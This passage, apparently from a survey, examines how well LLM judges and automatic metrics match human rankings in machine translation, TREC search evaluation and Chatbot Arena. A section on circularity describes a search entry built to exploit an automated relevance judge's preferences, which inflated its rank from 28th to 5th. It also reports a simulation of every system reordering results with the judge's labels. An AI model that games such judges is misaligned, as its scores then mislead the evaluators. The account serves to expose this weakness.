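| Human gap significant at 0.001 | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| Human p-value between 0.001 and 0.05 | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |

The same metric can look mediocre or excellent depending on which pairs an evaluator counts. Including every pair penalises metrics for disagreeing with human results that may be due to chance. Judging by the figures, COMET agreed with people on about 70% of the 1,627 pairs without a significant difference in human scores, and BLEU on about 60%. But excluding these pairs also removes the hardest decisions. The last row is informative because it covers pairs that people could tell apart, though not by an overwhelming margin. BLEU was wrong on about a quarter of those pairs.

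Pooled accuracy may also hide failures on one kind of text. On 78 significant pairs from parliamentary discussions, COMET was right 93.6% of the time and BLEU only 61.5%.

Kocmi and colleagues selected pairs by whether the human gap was significant, which developers can't know when they have only a metric's scores. Deutsch and colleagues instead selected pairs by the size of the metric's gap, which developers can see. They also ran each metric on the whole test set, not just on the outputs that people had rated. Scoring the additional outputs takes little effort, and the larger sample made their estimates of the correlation more precise.

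*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) likewise relates the size of a metric's score gap to pairwise accuracy, using a large proprietary collection of translation ratings and public WMT data. Unlike a single correlation, this shows how often people agree with the judge's ranking of two systems when their scores differ by, say, 2 points. A developer can then require a larger gap for a high-stakes decision.

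### Significance and soft pairwise accuracy

Even with perfect pairwise accuracy, a judge can lead to different conclusions than human ratings, because one may show a clear winner where the other shows a near tie. Mathur and colleagues distinguished two kinds of error. If a higher metric score is enough to accept a new system, some accepted systems will be no better to human readers. If a larger improvement is required, some systems that people prefer will be rejected. They concluded that avoiding the first error with the leading metrics of 2019 would require unrealistically large improvements in score.

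*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) introduced soft pairwise accuracy, which takes uncertainty into account. For each pair, a significance test on the human ratings gives a one-sided p-value. It is near 0 if the ratings strongly favour system A, near 1 if they strongly favour B and 0.5 if they favour neither. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second p-value, and

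soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Suppose the human p-value is 0.45 and the metric's is 0.55. Ordinary pairwise accuracy treats this as a complete failure, because the human ratings and the metric slightly favour different systems. Soft pairwise accuracy gives 0.9 out of 1, because neither gives much evidence that one system is better. If the human p-value is 0.01 and the metric's is 0.45, ordinary accuracy treats this as a complete success, but soft pairwise accuracy gives only 0.56.

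Soft pairwise accuracy varied less than ordinary pairwise accuracy when the number of systems or human ratings changed. It also distinguished more metrics from one another. Five systems form only ten pairs, so ordinary accuracy can take just 11 values and metrics often tie. WMT adopted the soft version as the official system-level measure for its 2024 metrics task.

The measure can understate agreement when a language-model judge grades many more answers than people do. If the judge's p-value is 0.001 and a small human study of the same pair has a p-value of 0.2, the judge gets only 0.8 out of 1, even if both estimate the same gap. Computing both p-values from the same answers avoids most of this problem.

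### Testing for differential bias

Rank correlations and pairwise accuracy detect differential bias only once it has changed the order of some systems. A more direct test subtracts the human score from the judge's score for each output and compares the average difference across systems. Statisticians call this a test for a judge-by-system interaction, because it checks whether the effect of replacing human raters with the judge depends on the system. With two systems, it can be a t-test on the per-output differences.

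Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a study of how descriptions of a language model affect its users. The 162 participants used GPT or Claude models to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5. Three human raters, who did not know which model each participant had used, scored a sample of 54 submissions for each task.

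GPT-5 gave the sampled GPT outputs an average score of 3.85, which was 0.33 points above the human raters' average of 3.52. It scored Claude outputs 0.15 points above the human average. The 0.18-point difference favours the judge's own model family, but Morabito and colleagues report that it is not significant (p = 0.07).

A non-significant result does not show that the offsets are equal. If the p-value is two-sided and the estimate roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.38. The data are therefore compatible with both no differential bias and twice the differential bias observed in the study.

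Across all 162 participants, the judge scored GPT outputs 0.15 points higher than Claude outputs (p = 0.006). The estimated differential bias is larger than this gap, so it could account for all of it.

An offset that favours GPT is less of a problem for the study's main comparisons. Participants saw descriptions that overstated, matched or understated their model's ability, and each description appeared equally often with both families, so the offset cancels in comparisons between descriptions. It also cancels in comparisons between stronger and weaker models, as long as it is the same for every GPT model. But if GPT-5 inflated the scores of stronger models more than those of weaker ones in both families, the measured effect of model strength would be too large, and a test that compares only the families would not reveal the error.

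To claim that the offsets are effectively equal, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference in offsets that would be harmless. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out differences above the margin and below its negative. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those two limits.

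The margin has to be smaller than the human gaps that the judge needs to detect. In the GPT and Claude data, the 90% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.34. The study could therefore support equivalence only with a margin above 0.34 points, nearly three times the human gap of 0.12 between the two families in the sample. With a margin of 0.1, an evaluator would need more than eight times as many rated submissions to have an 80% chance of passing if the offsets were truly equal.

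### How little a few systems can show

The number of systems limits how much a ranking test can show, however many outputs each system produces. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* compared five models' interpretations of excerpts from interviews with teachers. People ranked GPT-5.1 first, followed by Qwen 3, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Command R+. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked Qwen first, followed by Llama, GPT-5.1, Command R+ and Gemini. The two rankings ordered three of the ten pairs differently, so tau was 0.4 and rho was 0.60.

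The study gives a p-value of 0.28 for that rho, which matches a standard approximation for larger samples. An exact value is easy to calculate for five systems because they have only 120 possible orders. Rho is at least 0.60 in 21 of them and at most −0.60 in another 21, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.35.

The approximation matters more for two stronger correlations. The judge's faithfulness and correctness metrics each had a rho of 0.90 with human ratings of coherence, and the study reports a p-value of 0.04 for both. But of the 120 possible orders, one matches the human ranking and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so five have a rho of at least 0.90. Counting the five at the opposite extreme gives a p-value of 10/120, or 0.083. With five systems, only a perfect or perfectly reversed ranking is significant at the 5% level, and with four systems, neither is. The study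 also calculated 20 correlations between the judge's metrics and the human criteria, so a few high values would be unsurprising.

The paper recommends using a judge to eliminate weak models, because people and the judge agreed on the bottom two. A random ranking would put the same two models last one time in ten. The human scores were also based on only 12 responses per model, and each model's responses were about different excerpts, so the human ranking may partly reflect which excerpts each model got.

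Mathur and colleagues show how unstable such small sets can be. They ranked German-to-English systems by human score and calculated correlations for each successive group of four. BLEU's correlation was −1 for the systems in first to fourth place and 1 for those in second to fifth. They argue that WMT, with typically 10 to 15 systems per language pair, had too few to show whether metrics become unreliable for high-quality systems, as earlier work had suggested.

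With ten systems, a rho of about 0.65 is significant at the 5% level. Significance here only rules out that the judge's ranking is unrelated to the human one, which is a low standard for a judge that will choose between products. An observed Pearson correlation of 0.9 across ten systems has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98, so the true correlation may be much lower.

### Resampling outputs and systems

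Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval for almost any of these measures without a special formula. To resample outputs, an evaluator randomly draws as many test questions as the original set contains, with replacement, keeps the human and judge scores for each question together, and recalculates the coefficient. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form an approximate 95% confidence interval. This interval shows how much the result might change if the same systems answered a different set of similar questions.

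Someone who plans to use the judge on new systems needs to resample the systems too. Resampling pairs of systems as if they were independent would make the interval too narrow. In a ranking of five systems, each system appears in four of the ten pairs, so misjudging one system can make several pairs wrong.

With very few systems, leaving out one at a time is more informative than bootstrapping. In the five-system example, removing either system 4 or system 5 raises tau from 0.8 to 1, while removing any one of the other three lowers it to 0.67. This shows that the judge's only error is in how it orders systems 4 and 5, the top two.

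### Human agreement as a benchmark

Because human ratings contain noise, Wei and Jia suggest publishing an upper bound next to each metric's pairwise accuracy. If noise puts 5% of the pairs in a human study in the wrong order, a perfect judge would match the human order on about 95% of pairs. An evaluator can roughly estimate the noise by splitting the human raters into two groups and comparing their rankings of the systems.

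Human agreement is a fair benchmark only if the comparison is like for like. In the study of GPT and Claude users, the average correlation between two human raters was 0.298 and the correlation between the judge and the average of three raters was 0.301. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, and treat human agreement as a practical ceiling. But an average of three raters is less noisy than one rater, so it is easier to correlate with. If two raters correlate at r, another rater of the same kind should correlate with the average of three at about

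r × √3 / √(1 + 2r)

The last column applies this formula to their results.

| Task | Two human raters | Judge and average of three raters | Expected for a fourth human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Message to employer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

By this standard, GPT-5 was somewhat better than an additional human rater at judging images, but its correlation on the two writing tasks was only about half that of the additional rater. Averaging the three tasks hides this difference. Because the samples are small, the figures give only a rough idea of the judge's quality. They also describe individual submissions, so they give no direct evidence about how the judge ranks models.

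### Correlation is not agreement

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommend the intraclass correlation for testing whether raters give the same scores, because ordinary correlations ignore whether one rater scores consistently higher than another. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items scored, so a constant offset between raters lowers it.

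For the five-system judge with equal error rates, Pearson's r is 1 but the intraclass correlation is only 0.57. A version of the intraclass correlation that ignores constant offsets gives 0.88, which is below 1 because the judge's gaps between systems are smaller than the human ones. This version is suitable for testing a claim that the gaps are equal, while the stricter first version also requires the score levels to be equal.

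Li and colleagues used the strict version to compare 12 human raters with six language models on 150 items. Agreement between the two groups' average scores was highest on a 0–5 scale and lowest on a 0–10 scale, although the raters within each group agreed well on both. The choice of scale can therefore change how closely a judge matches people, even when the model and outputs stay the same.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested correlation first, then agreement. They used 54 language models to score 1,994 answers against reference answers, and three experts scored the same answers. Thirty-six models had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average expert score. Han and colleagues then calculated Cohen's kappa between each model and each expert, and compared it with the average kappa of 0.801 between experts. Of the 36 models, 27 passed this test. GPT-4o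 was among the nine that failed, with a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728.

The number of models that passed depends heavily on the cutoff. A model passed if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human average. That standard deviation came from only three values, one for each pair of experts. With a cutoff of half a standard deviation, 18 models would have passed, and with 1.96 standard deviations, 33. The human average and standard deviation also varied slightly from model to model, so Mixtral-8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754 while Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753.

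Both stages concern agreement on single answers rather than on systems. The answers came from four language models, so Han and colleagues could also have used the same data to test system rankings, but they do not report whether each judge ranked the four models in the same order as the experts did.

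## Evidence from search engines re-ranked with new relevance judgements

Since the 1960s, search researchers have tested a form of trend replication by replacing the human labels in an evaluation and checking whether the search systems stay in the same order. Much of the evidence comes from TREC (the Text Retrieval Conference), an annual evaluation organised by NIST, the US standards institute.

TREC's organisers give every team the same documents and search requests, called topics, and each team's system returns a ranked list of documents for every topic. The collection is too large for anyone to read in full, so the organisers pool the top-ranked documents for each topic. The person who wrote the topic then reads the pool and marks the relevant documents. These labels, called relevance judgements, determine every system's score. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*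 (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports that assessors spent more than 700 hours judging 86,000 documents for one year's 50 topics, at a cost of about $15,000.

To test how much a ranking of search systems depends on the assessor, researchers have someone else label the same documents. They then recalculate the systems' scores and compare the two rankings, usually with Kendall's tau. The search results stay the same, so any change in the order of the systems comes from the labels.

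### Replacing one person with another

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, ran this test on TREC collections, extending a conference paper by Voorhees (1998). Two additional assessors labelled a sample of the documents for each topic. Voorhees also created new answer keys by randomly choosing one of the three assessors' labels for each topic. Fifty topics allow 3⁵⁰ such keys, and the share of sampled keys that reverse the order of two systems measures how fragile their comparison is.

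The assessors disagreed a lot, with an overlap of about 0.36. Overlap is the number of documents that all the assessors called relevant divided by the number that any of them did. But tau between the system rankings was 0.89, so a change of assessor reversed only about 5.5% of pairs of systems. The rankings probably changed little because neither strictness nor odd decisions consistently favour a particular system. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, and an odd decision about one document affects only one topic out of dozens.

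This result helps explain why search researchers treat a tau of 0.9 as a pass mark. *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voorhees considered rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 equivalent and those below 0.8 noticeably different. Replacing one person with another gives a tau of about 0.9, so new labels that reach this level change the ranking no more than a second qualified assessor would.

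That reasoning holds only where system rankings based on different human assessors' labels correlate at a tau of about 0.9. For a question-answering task, TREC's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a mean tau of 0.963 between rankings based on single assessors' labels. A machine judge with a tau of 0.9 on that task would reverse more than twice as many pairs of systems as a change of assessor would.

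### The same test on modern search systems

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's test on the collection from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, which has short passages, four grades of relevance and no written description of what the searcher wants. Eight search researchers relabelled passages for its 43 topics, with two researchers per topic.

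When a query had no description, annotators sometimes imagined different searchers. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator pictured a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other pictured someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions, and judged almost every passage irrelevant.

When Parry and colleagues reduced the four relevance grades to relevant and irrelevant, overlap with the original labels was between 0.45 and 0.48, similar to earlier studies. They also report an overlap of 0.15, far below Voorhees's figure, but it counts agreement on all four grades. The 0.15 may be a mistake, because the overlaps behind it are identical to the Cohen's kappa values in the same table for all four groups of annotators.

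The rankings were again stable. Tau with the official ranking averaged 0.897 when the answer keys mixed old and new labels, and 0.879 when they used only new labels.

Some newer systems changed rank more than the average suggests. The most variable were those that used large language models or were trained to imitate them. GPT-4o fell significantly when it reordered results from BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, but was steadier when it reordered a neural system's results. RankZephyr, which was trained to depend less on the initial order, often rose. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same collection have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions. Sensitivity to the initial order is another possible cause of the rank changes.

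They also scored the new annotators as if they were a search system. Ranking documents by the annotators' average grades gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81 under the original labels. This measure gives more credit for highly relevant documents and for placing them nearer the top of the first ten results, and a perfect list scores 1. The best search systems already score 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored 0.85 might therefore be better at predicting the original assessors' choices than at helping other searchers, so the collection can no longer reliably show improvements among the best systems.

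### Replacing people with a language model

Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel 10,828 passages from TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track and used the labels to rank the track's 63 systems. Each label cost about 1 cent, compared with 25 cents for a human label in a similar study.

The model often disagreed with the assessors. It accepted only 42% of the passages that they called relevant, and 17% of the others. Kappa on these binary labels was 0.26, half the 0.52 that an earlier study found between two kinds of human judgement. Yet the same system came first under both sets of labels, and tau between the two system rankings was 0.86 on nDCG@10.

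GPT-3.5's labels made it harder to tell systems apart. Faggioli and colleagues tested every pair of systems for a significant difference in mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when relevant documents are ranked earlier. They found a significant difference in 72% of the pairs with human labels and 65% with GPT-3.5's. One would expect this drop if the model's errors shrink the gaps between systems. Some of the significant differences may be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for testing almost 2,000 pairs.

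Faggioli and colleagues advised against replacing human assessors, but a later group drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) released *UMBRELA*, an open-source version of a relevance judge developed at Microsoft Bing. TREC used it in its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which systems find passages for a language model to use in its answers. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared UMBRELA's labels with human ones across 77 sets of results from 19 teams.

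The assessors were stricter than UMBRELA, but tau was 0.89, the same as in Voorhees's study of human assessors. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well whole systems perform. They also found that having people work with the model's labels did not clearly improve the rankings.

### Agreement among the best systems

Clarke and Dietz (2024) reject that conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Their first objection is that weak systems inflate tau, because almost any judge can identify them. When they removed the bottom 15 of 75 systems, tau fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Those 15 appear in 36% of all pairs of systems, so many of the judge's correct decisions were easy.

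Among the 20 best systems, tau was 0.51, so the judge and the human assessors ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. The assessors ranked the judge's top system fifth, and the judge ranked theirs sixth. Researchers rely on comparisons among the top systems to show that a new method beats the best existing ones.

The human ranking is uncertain too. Assessors labelled only 27 of the 301 queries, and neither ranking has published error bars. A second set of human labels might have produced a tau well below 0.89 among the top 20, since close systems are harder to order. The figure of 0.51 shows that the judge is an unreliable guide to the human ranking at the top, but it doesn't measure how much worse the judge is than another person would be.

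Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness over five years of the Deep Learning track. When systems were ranked by nDCG, tau between the rankings from human and GPT-4 labels was 0.80 to 0.90, and tau-AP, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.77 to 0.85. When systems were ranked by average precision, it was only 0.49 to 0.72, and some systems moved by more than 40 places.

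GPT-4's labels also produced more significant differences than human labels did. With equal numbers of topics, they showed significant differences in nDCG for 36% to 67% of the pairs for which human labels had shown none. Otero and colleagues call these false positives, but the tests with human labels, some of which used only 43 topics, could have missed real differences. The two sets of labels also covered different topics, which may explain part of the disagreement. Otero and colleagues did not compare human labels across two sets of topics, which would have shown how large that part is.

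### When the judge and the systems use the same method

Clarke and Dietz's second objection is that an automated judge does the same task as a search system, predicting which documents are relevant, so a team can put the judge, or something close to it, inside its system. In their reanalysis, one system scored 0.81 when UMBRELA judged relevance but only 0.63 when people did.

Clarke's team built an entry to show how a system could exploit an automated judge's preferences. It pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then compared the best ones in pairs. The entry ranked 5th when UMBRELA judged relevance and 28th when people did. The team used a prompt from an earlier study, so a developer does not need a copy of the judge to exploit its preferences.

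Borrowing from the judge can also improve a search system. In another entry, the team used a language model to reorder the track's standard baseline results. This moved the baseline from 9th to 4th place with human labels and from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did this, by using UMBRELA's own labels to reorder each system's results.

| Systems, by human score | Tau, original results | Tau, results reordered with UMBRELA |
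|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Re-ranking consistently raised the human scores, so the systems did improve, but UMBRELA's scores rose far more. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judges. A tau of −0.40 among five systems means that UMBRELA reversed the human order for seven of the ten pairs, although tau is unstable with so few systems. The simulation is also a worst case, because every system re-ranked its results using the same labels that later scored it.

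Faggioli and colleagues had considered the reply that developers may be unable to copy a judge that is much larger and slower than a practical search engine, or that has information the engines lack. They doubted that these barriers would last. A search system can use a large, slow model if it only reorders a few documents, and if a judge can gather extra information automatically, so can a search system.

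The distinction between judges and systems has become less clear since then. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) describes an entry that combines retrieval and text generation with "ensemble judging". *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tests models built to reorder search results as judges.

### Random labels and the judge's ceiling

In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Ian Soboroff, a NIST researcher who helps run TREC, gives two further reasons to distrust a high tau. He recalls a 2001 experiment in which he and two colleagues labelled randomly chosen documents from the TREC pools as relevant. The resulting ranking of systems still partly resembled the official one, but the best systems looked like the worst.

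Two other researchers later explained why random relevance labels can partly reproduce the official ranking. In one TREC collection, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, compared with 3 for each irrelevant one. Random labels favor systems that retrieve the same documents as other systems, and those systems are usually better. But random labels underrate the best systems, which also find relevant documents that the others miss. An automated judge could therefore achieve some correlation with the official ranking without reading any documents.

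Soboroff also argues that an evaluation cannot measure performance better than its answer key. Suppose people consider documents A and B relevant, but the judge wrongly labels B irrelevant and C relevant. A system that returns A and B scores 100% against the human labels and 50% against the judge's. A system that uses the same model as the judge returns A and C, and scores 50% against the human labels and 100% against the judge's. Soboroff concludes that scoring with a language model's labels will undervalue any system that is better than the model.

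An imperfect judge can still detect improvement if its error rates are the same for every system. The ceiling distorts the ranking when some systems make the same mistakes as the judge, as the second system does here, so the ceiling is closely related to circularity.

Human answer keys have a ceiling too, as the annotators' score of 0.81 shows. Soboroff acknowledges this, but argues that human performance is the standard search systems are meant to reach. He also accepts that a model can be a useful judge if it has information the systems lack, such as human relevance judgements for the same topics.

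### Results from Brazilian legal search

Defenders of automated judges now base their case partly on newer models and on how poorly a single person can judge relevance. Fernandes and colleagues built a collection of 14,469 legal documents and 46 queries from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors labelled the documents retrieved for each query, and the average of their labels served as the reference. Three language models, each with two prompts, labelled the same documents.

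The models were generally more lenient than the auditors, and kappa between a model and an auditor ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. The table gives tau with the reference ranking of 15 search systems. Two auditors judged almost every document, while the other two skipped 11% to 12%.

| Measure | Language models | Auditors with nearly complete labels | Auditors with more gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the first ten results that are relevant (P@10) | 0.79–0.87 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.67–0.86 |
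| Recall: share of all relevant documents in the first ten (R@10) | 0.77–0.85 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.16–0.30 |
| nDCG@10 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.54 |
| Position of the first relevant result (MRR) | 0.83–0.94 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.77–0.79 |

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that language models can support comparisons based on nDCG or MRR, but not on precision or recall. They suggest that a model may be a stable alternative when a project can afford only one human assessor.

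The comparison with single auditors is somewhat biased in both directions. Including each auditor's labels in the reference raised that auditor's tau, but missing labels lowered it for two of them. Compared with the two auditors whose labels were nearly complete, the models did worse on recall, slightly worse on precision and nDCG, and about as well on MRR.

The weak results on precision do not necessarily mean that the models judged relevance badly. All 15 systems had precision between 13.7% and 19.1%, so small errors could change their order. A single document changes a query's precision by 10 points. Eight systems were also versions of BM25. Most of the models' 90% confidence intervals extended below 0.9, even on nDCG.

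The study also gives an example of a large offset that had little effect on the ranking of search engines. DeepSeek-V3.2's labels were closest to the auditors', with an average error of 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 overrated documents by about 0.5. Yet on MRR those two reached a tau of 0.94 with both prompts, while DeepSeek reached 0.83 to 0.85.

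*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) proposes that a model should eventually make the decisions it is confident about and leave the rest to people. This would save much of the cost, but it would not catch the model's confident errors.

### Why a stable human ranking does not validate a machine judge

Voorhees found that people can disagree about most relevant documents without disturbing the ranking of search engines. The ranking survives because human disagreements mostly cancel out. A model's disagreements with people may not, so it could change the ranking even if it disagrees with people no more than they disagree with each other. Faggioli and colleagues similarly note that disagreement between assessors usually has no effect unless it has a systematic cause.

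Human errors cancel partly because several people share the work. According to Soboroff, a typical TREC track employs about six assessors, so one person's habits affect only some of the topics. Suppose each assessor's habits distort the gap between two systems by 4 points in a random direction. If six assessors label equal shares of the topics, the typical distortion of the overall gap is 4/√6, or about 1.6 points. A single model with a 4-point bias applies it to every topic, so the distortion stays at 4 points.

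Using several models may not help much, because they can share biases. In the Brazilian study, kappa was 0.63 to 0.91 between sets of model labels, but only 0.32 to 0.53 between models and auditors. Some of the highest values compare labels from the same model given two different prompts. Even so, averaging such labels would remove less error than averaging labels from six independent people.

Unlike the 1990s systems in Voorhees's study, a modern system can contain the model that judges it, and developers may adopt that model after it has passed its test as a judge. In Clarke and Dietz's simulation, UMBRELA's labels stayed the same, but tau among the top 60 systems fell from 0.84 to 0.63 because the systems had started to use those labels.

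A convincing test of a machine judge would include systems built on the same model as the judge, and would separately report agreement on the ranking of the best systems. It would also need a second set of human labels for the same topics, to show how much of the disagreement about those systems would remain if another person did the judging.

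## Evidence from language models ranked by judges and by human voters

An early study of language models found, as the search studies had, that a judge can mark individual answers badly and still rank systems well. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and people marked each answer right or wrong. Eleven language models and two word-matching rules then judged the same answers. One rule, "contains", passes an answer if any of the accepted answers appears in it.

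Thakur and colleagues measured item-level agreement with Scott's pi, which corrects for chance in nearly the same way as Cohen's kappa. On a scale where 100 is perfect, individual people averaged 96 against the majority verdict of three people. Two automated judges, Contains and the small language model Mistral 7B, scored 64 and 66. Yet their rankings of the nine models had Spearman correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the human ranking, about as high as GPT-4 Turbo's.

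Thakur and colleagues compare such judges to a very strict teacher who gives every student a low mark but keeps them in the right order. Gemma 2B, the judge with the lowest agreement, instead scored some models above the human score and others far below it.

The test was fairly easy for weak judges. Trivia questions have short accepted answers, and the nine models ranged from the smallest Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the gaps between them were probably wide. Most of the judges ordered the better models well but had more trouble with the poorer ones, the opposite of the pattern in search.

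### Judges compared with a public leaderboard

Open-ended questions have no list of accepted answers, so researchers often compare judges with Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a leaderboard. The model gives each system a strength s, chosen so that system A beats system B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B).

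*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judge set-ups on 63 systems' responses to 500 difficult prompts. Forty of the set-ups used ten language models, each prompted for judgements in four ways: a score out of 100, a grade from "very bad" to "very good", a yes/no answer, and a comparison with a fixed GPT-4 response. The other eight were reward models, which are trained to give a response a single quality score.

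The best set-up, Qwen2.5-72B giving verbal grades, had a tau of 0.83 with the Arena ranking, so it reversed the order of about one in twelve pairs of systems. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. The way a language model was asked for its scores affected the ranking nearly as much as the choice of model.

Item-level tests were poor predictors of how well judges rank systems. Gera and colleagues found that judges with higher accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of single comparisons, were not always better at ranking systems. Item-level results also vary by benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, and some judges moved by as many as 14 places in the rankings from one benchmark to another.

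Some of the judges in JuStRank exaggerated the gaps between systems. Where Arena voters preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues could not determine whether the judges recognise strong systems by superficial features or whether disagreement among voters pulls the human figures towards 50%. This exaggeration can help developers, because they need fewer responses to identify the better system.

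After correcting for the exaggeration, Gera and colleagues still found differential bias that many judges shared. Most of them overrated a model called Athene-70B, often placing it first. Human voters ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. The more a judge's bias varied between systems, the worse its ranking tended to be (r = −0.56).

The judges and the voters evaluated responses to different prompts. Arena had not published the prompts behind this part of its leaderboard, so Gera and colleagues used a separate set designed to resemble them. Some of the disagreement between judges and voters may therefore come from the difference in prompts.

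### How the set-up changes the result

Gao, Liu and colleagues (*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, 2025) showed how much a judge's ranking depends on other parts of the evaluation, such as the choice of prompts. They ranked 18 systems with 12 judges and two sets of prompts. With prompts from Arena Hard, a set built from difficult user questions, the ranking from GPT-4o's pairwise comparisons had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's. Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.84 on the same prompts but only 0.49 on those from AlpacaEval, an older set.

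The method of combining scores also affected how closely the judge's ranking matched the human one. When Llama 3.1 70B scored AlpacaEval responses one at a time, the systems' average scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the Arena ranking. The correlation rose to 0.88 when Gao and colleagues used the same scores only to decide which of two responses to a prompt was better, then ranked the systems by their wins. The weaker judges gave most responses nearly the same score, so the systems' averages hardly differed, but comparing scores prompt by prompt preserved the small differences. A low correlation with human rankings can therefore result from how the scores are combined rather than from the judge.

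Gao and colleagues also tested whether judges could rank systems of similar quality by calculating tau only for pairs with close Arena ratings. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by about 0.25 when the ratings differed by no more than roughly 40 points. A 40-point lead on Arena's scale means winning about 56% of votes. Deutsch and colleagues had found a similar drop for summarisation metrics, but noise in their small human study could explain part of it. Noise is a weaker explanation for the drop Gao and colleagues found, because they left out pairs whose Arena confidence intervals overlapped.

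Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, take a more favourable view of errors on close pairs. They argue that when judges rank texts, both their disagreement with people and their own inconsistency depend on how close the two texts are. Close pairs often matter least for recovering the overall ranking, so counting a judge's errors can make it look worse than it is. This is a good defence of a judge that produces a leaderboard of widely spaced systems, but it does not help a developer choosing between two versions of one model, because that decision is a single close pair.

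### A preregistered test on the same votes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim avoided JuStRank's problem with prompts by giving judges the same requests and responses that people had voted on. They used 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles from 2025, each consisting of a user's request, two responses and the user's vote. The battles covered nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairs. Each of five judges compared the responses in every battle twice, once in each order. If a judge's choice changed with the order, Han and Kim counted its verdict as a tie.

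Before collecting these verdicts, Han and Kim registered a prediction based on the earlier research. They expected the judges to agree poorly with individual votes, with a median kappa below 0.6, but to rank the systems well, with a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was low, at 0.217, but the median tau was only 0.667 (95% interval 0.556 to 0.722), so the prediction failed.

Voters had a statistically significant preference in 23 of the 33 pairs. The last two columns of the table show how many of those pairs also had a significant winner according to each judge, and how often that winner was the voters' choice.

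| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Pairs with a significant winner | Winners that matched the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.267 | 0.778 | 21 | 20 |

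Han and Kim define a judge's coverage as the share of the 23 pairs for which it found a significant winner, and its precision as the share of those winners that were correct. Luna had a coverage of 61% and a precision of 50%, so its significant results were no more reliable than chance. Sonnet and Opus missed several winners that voters had found, but nearly nine in ten of the winners they did find were correct.

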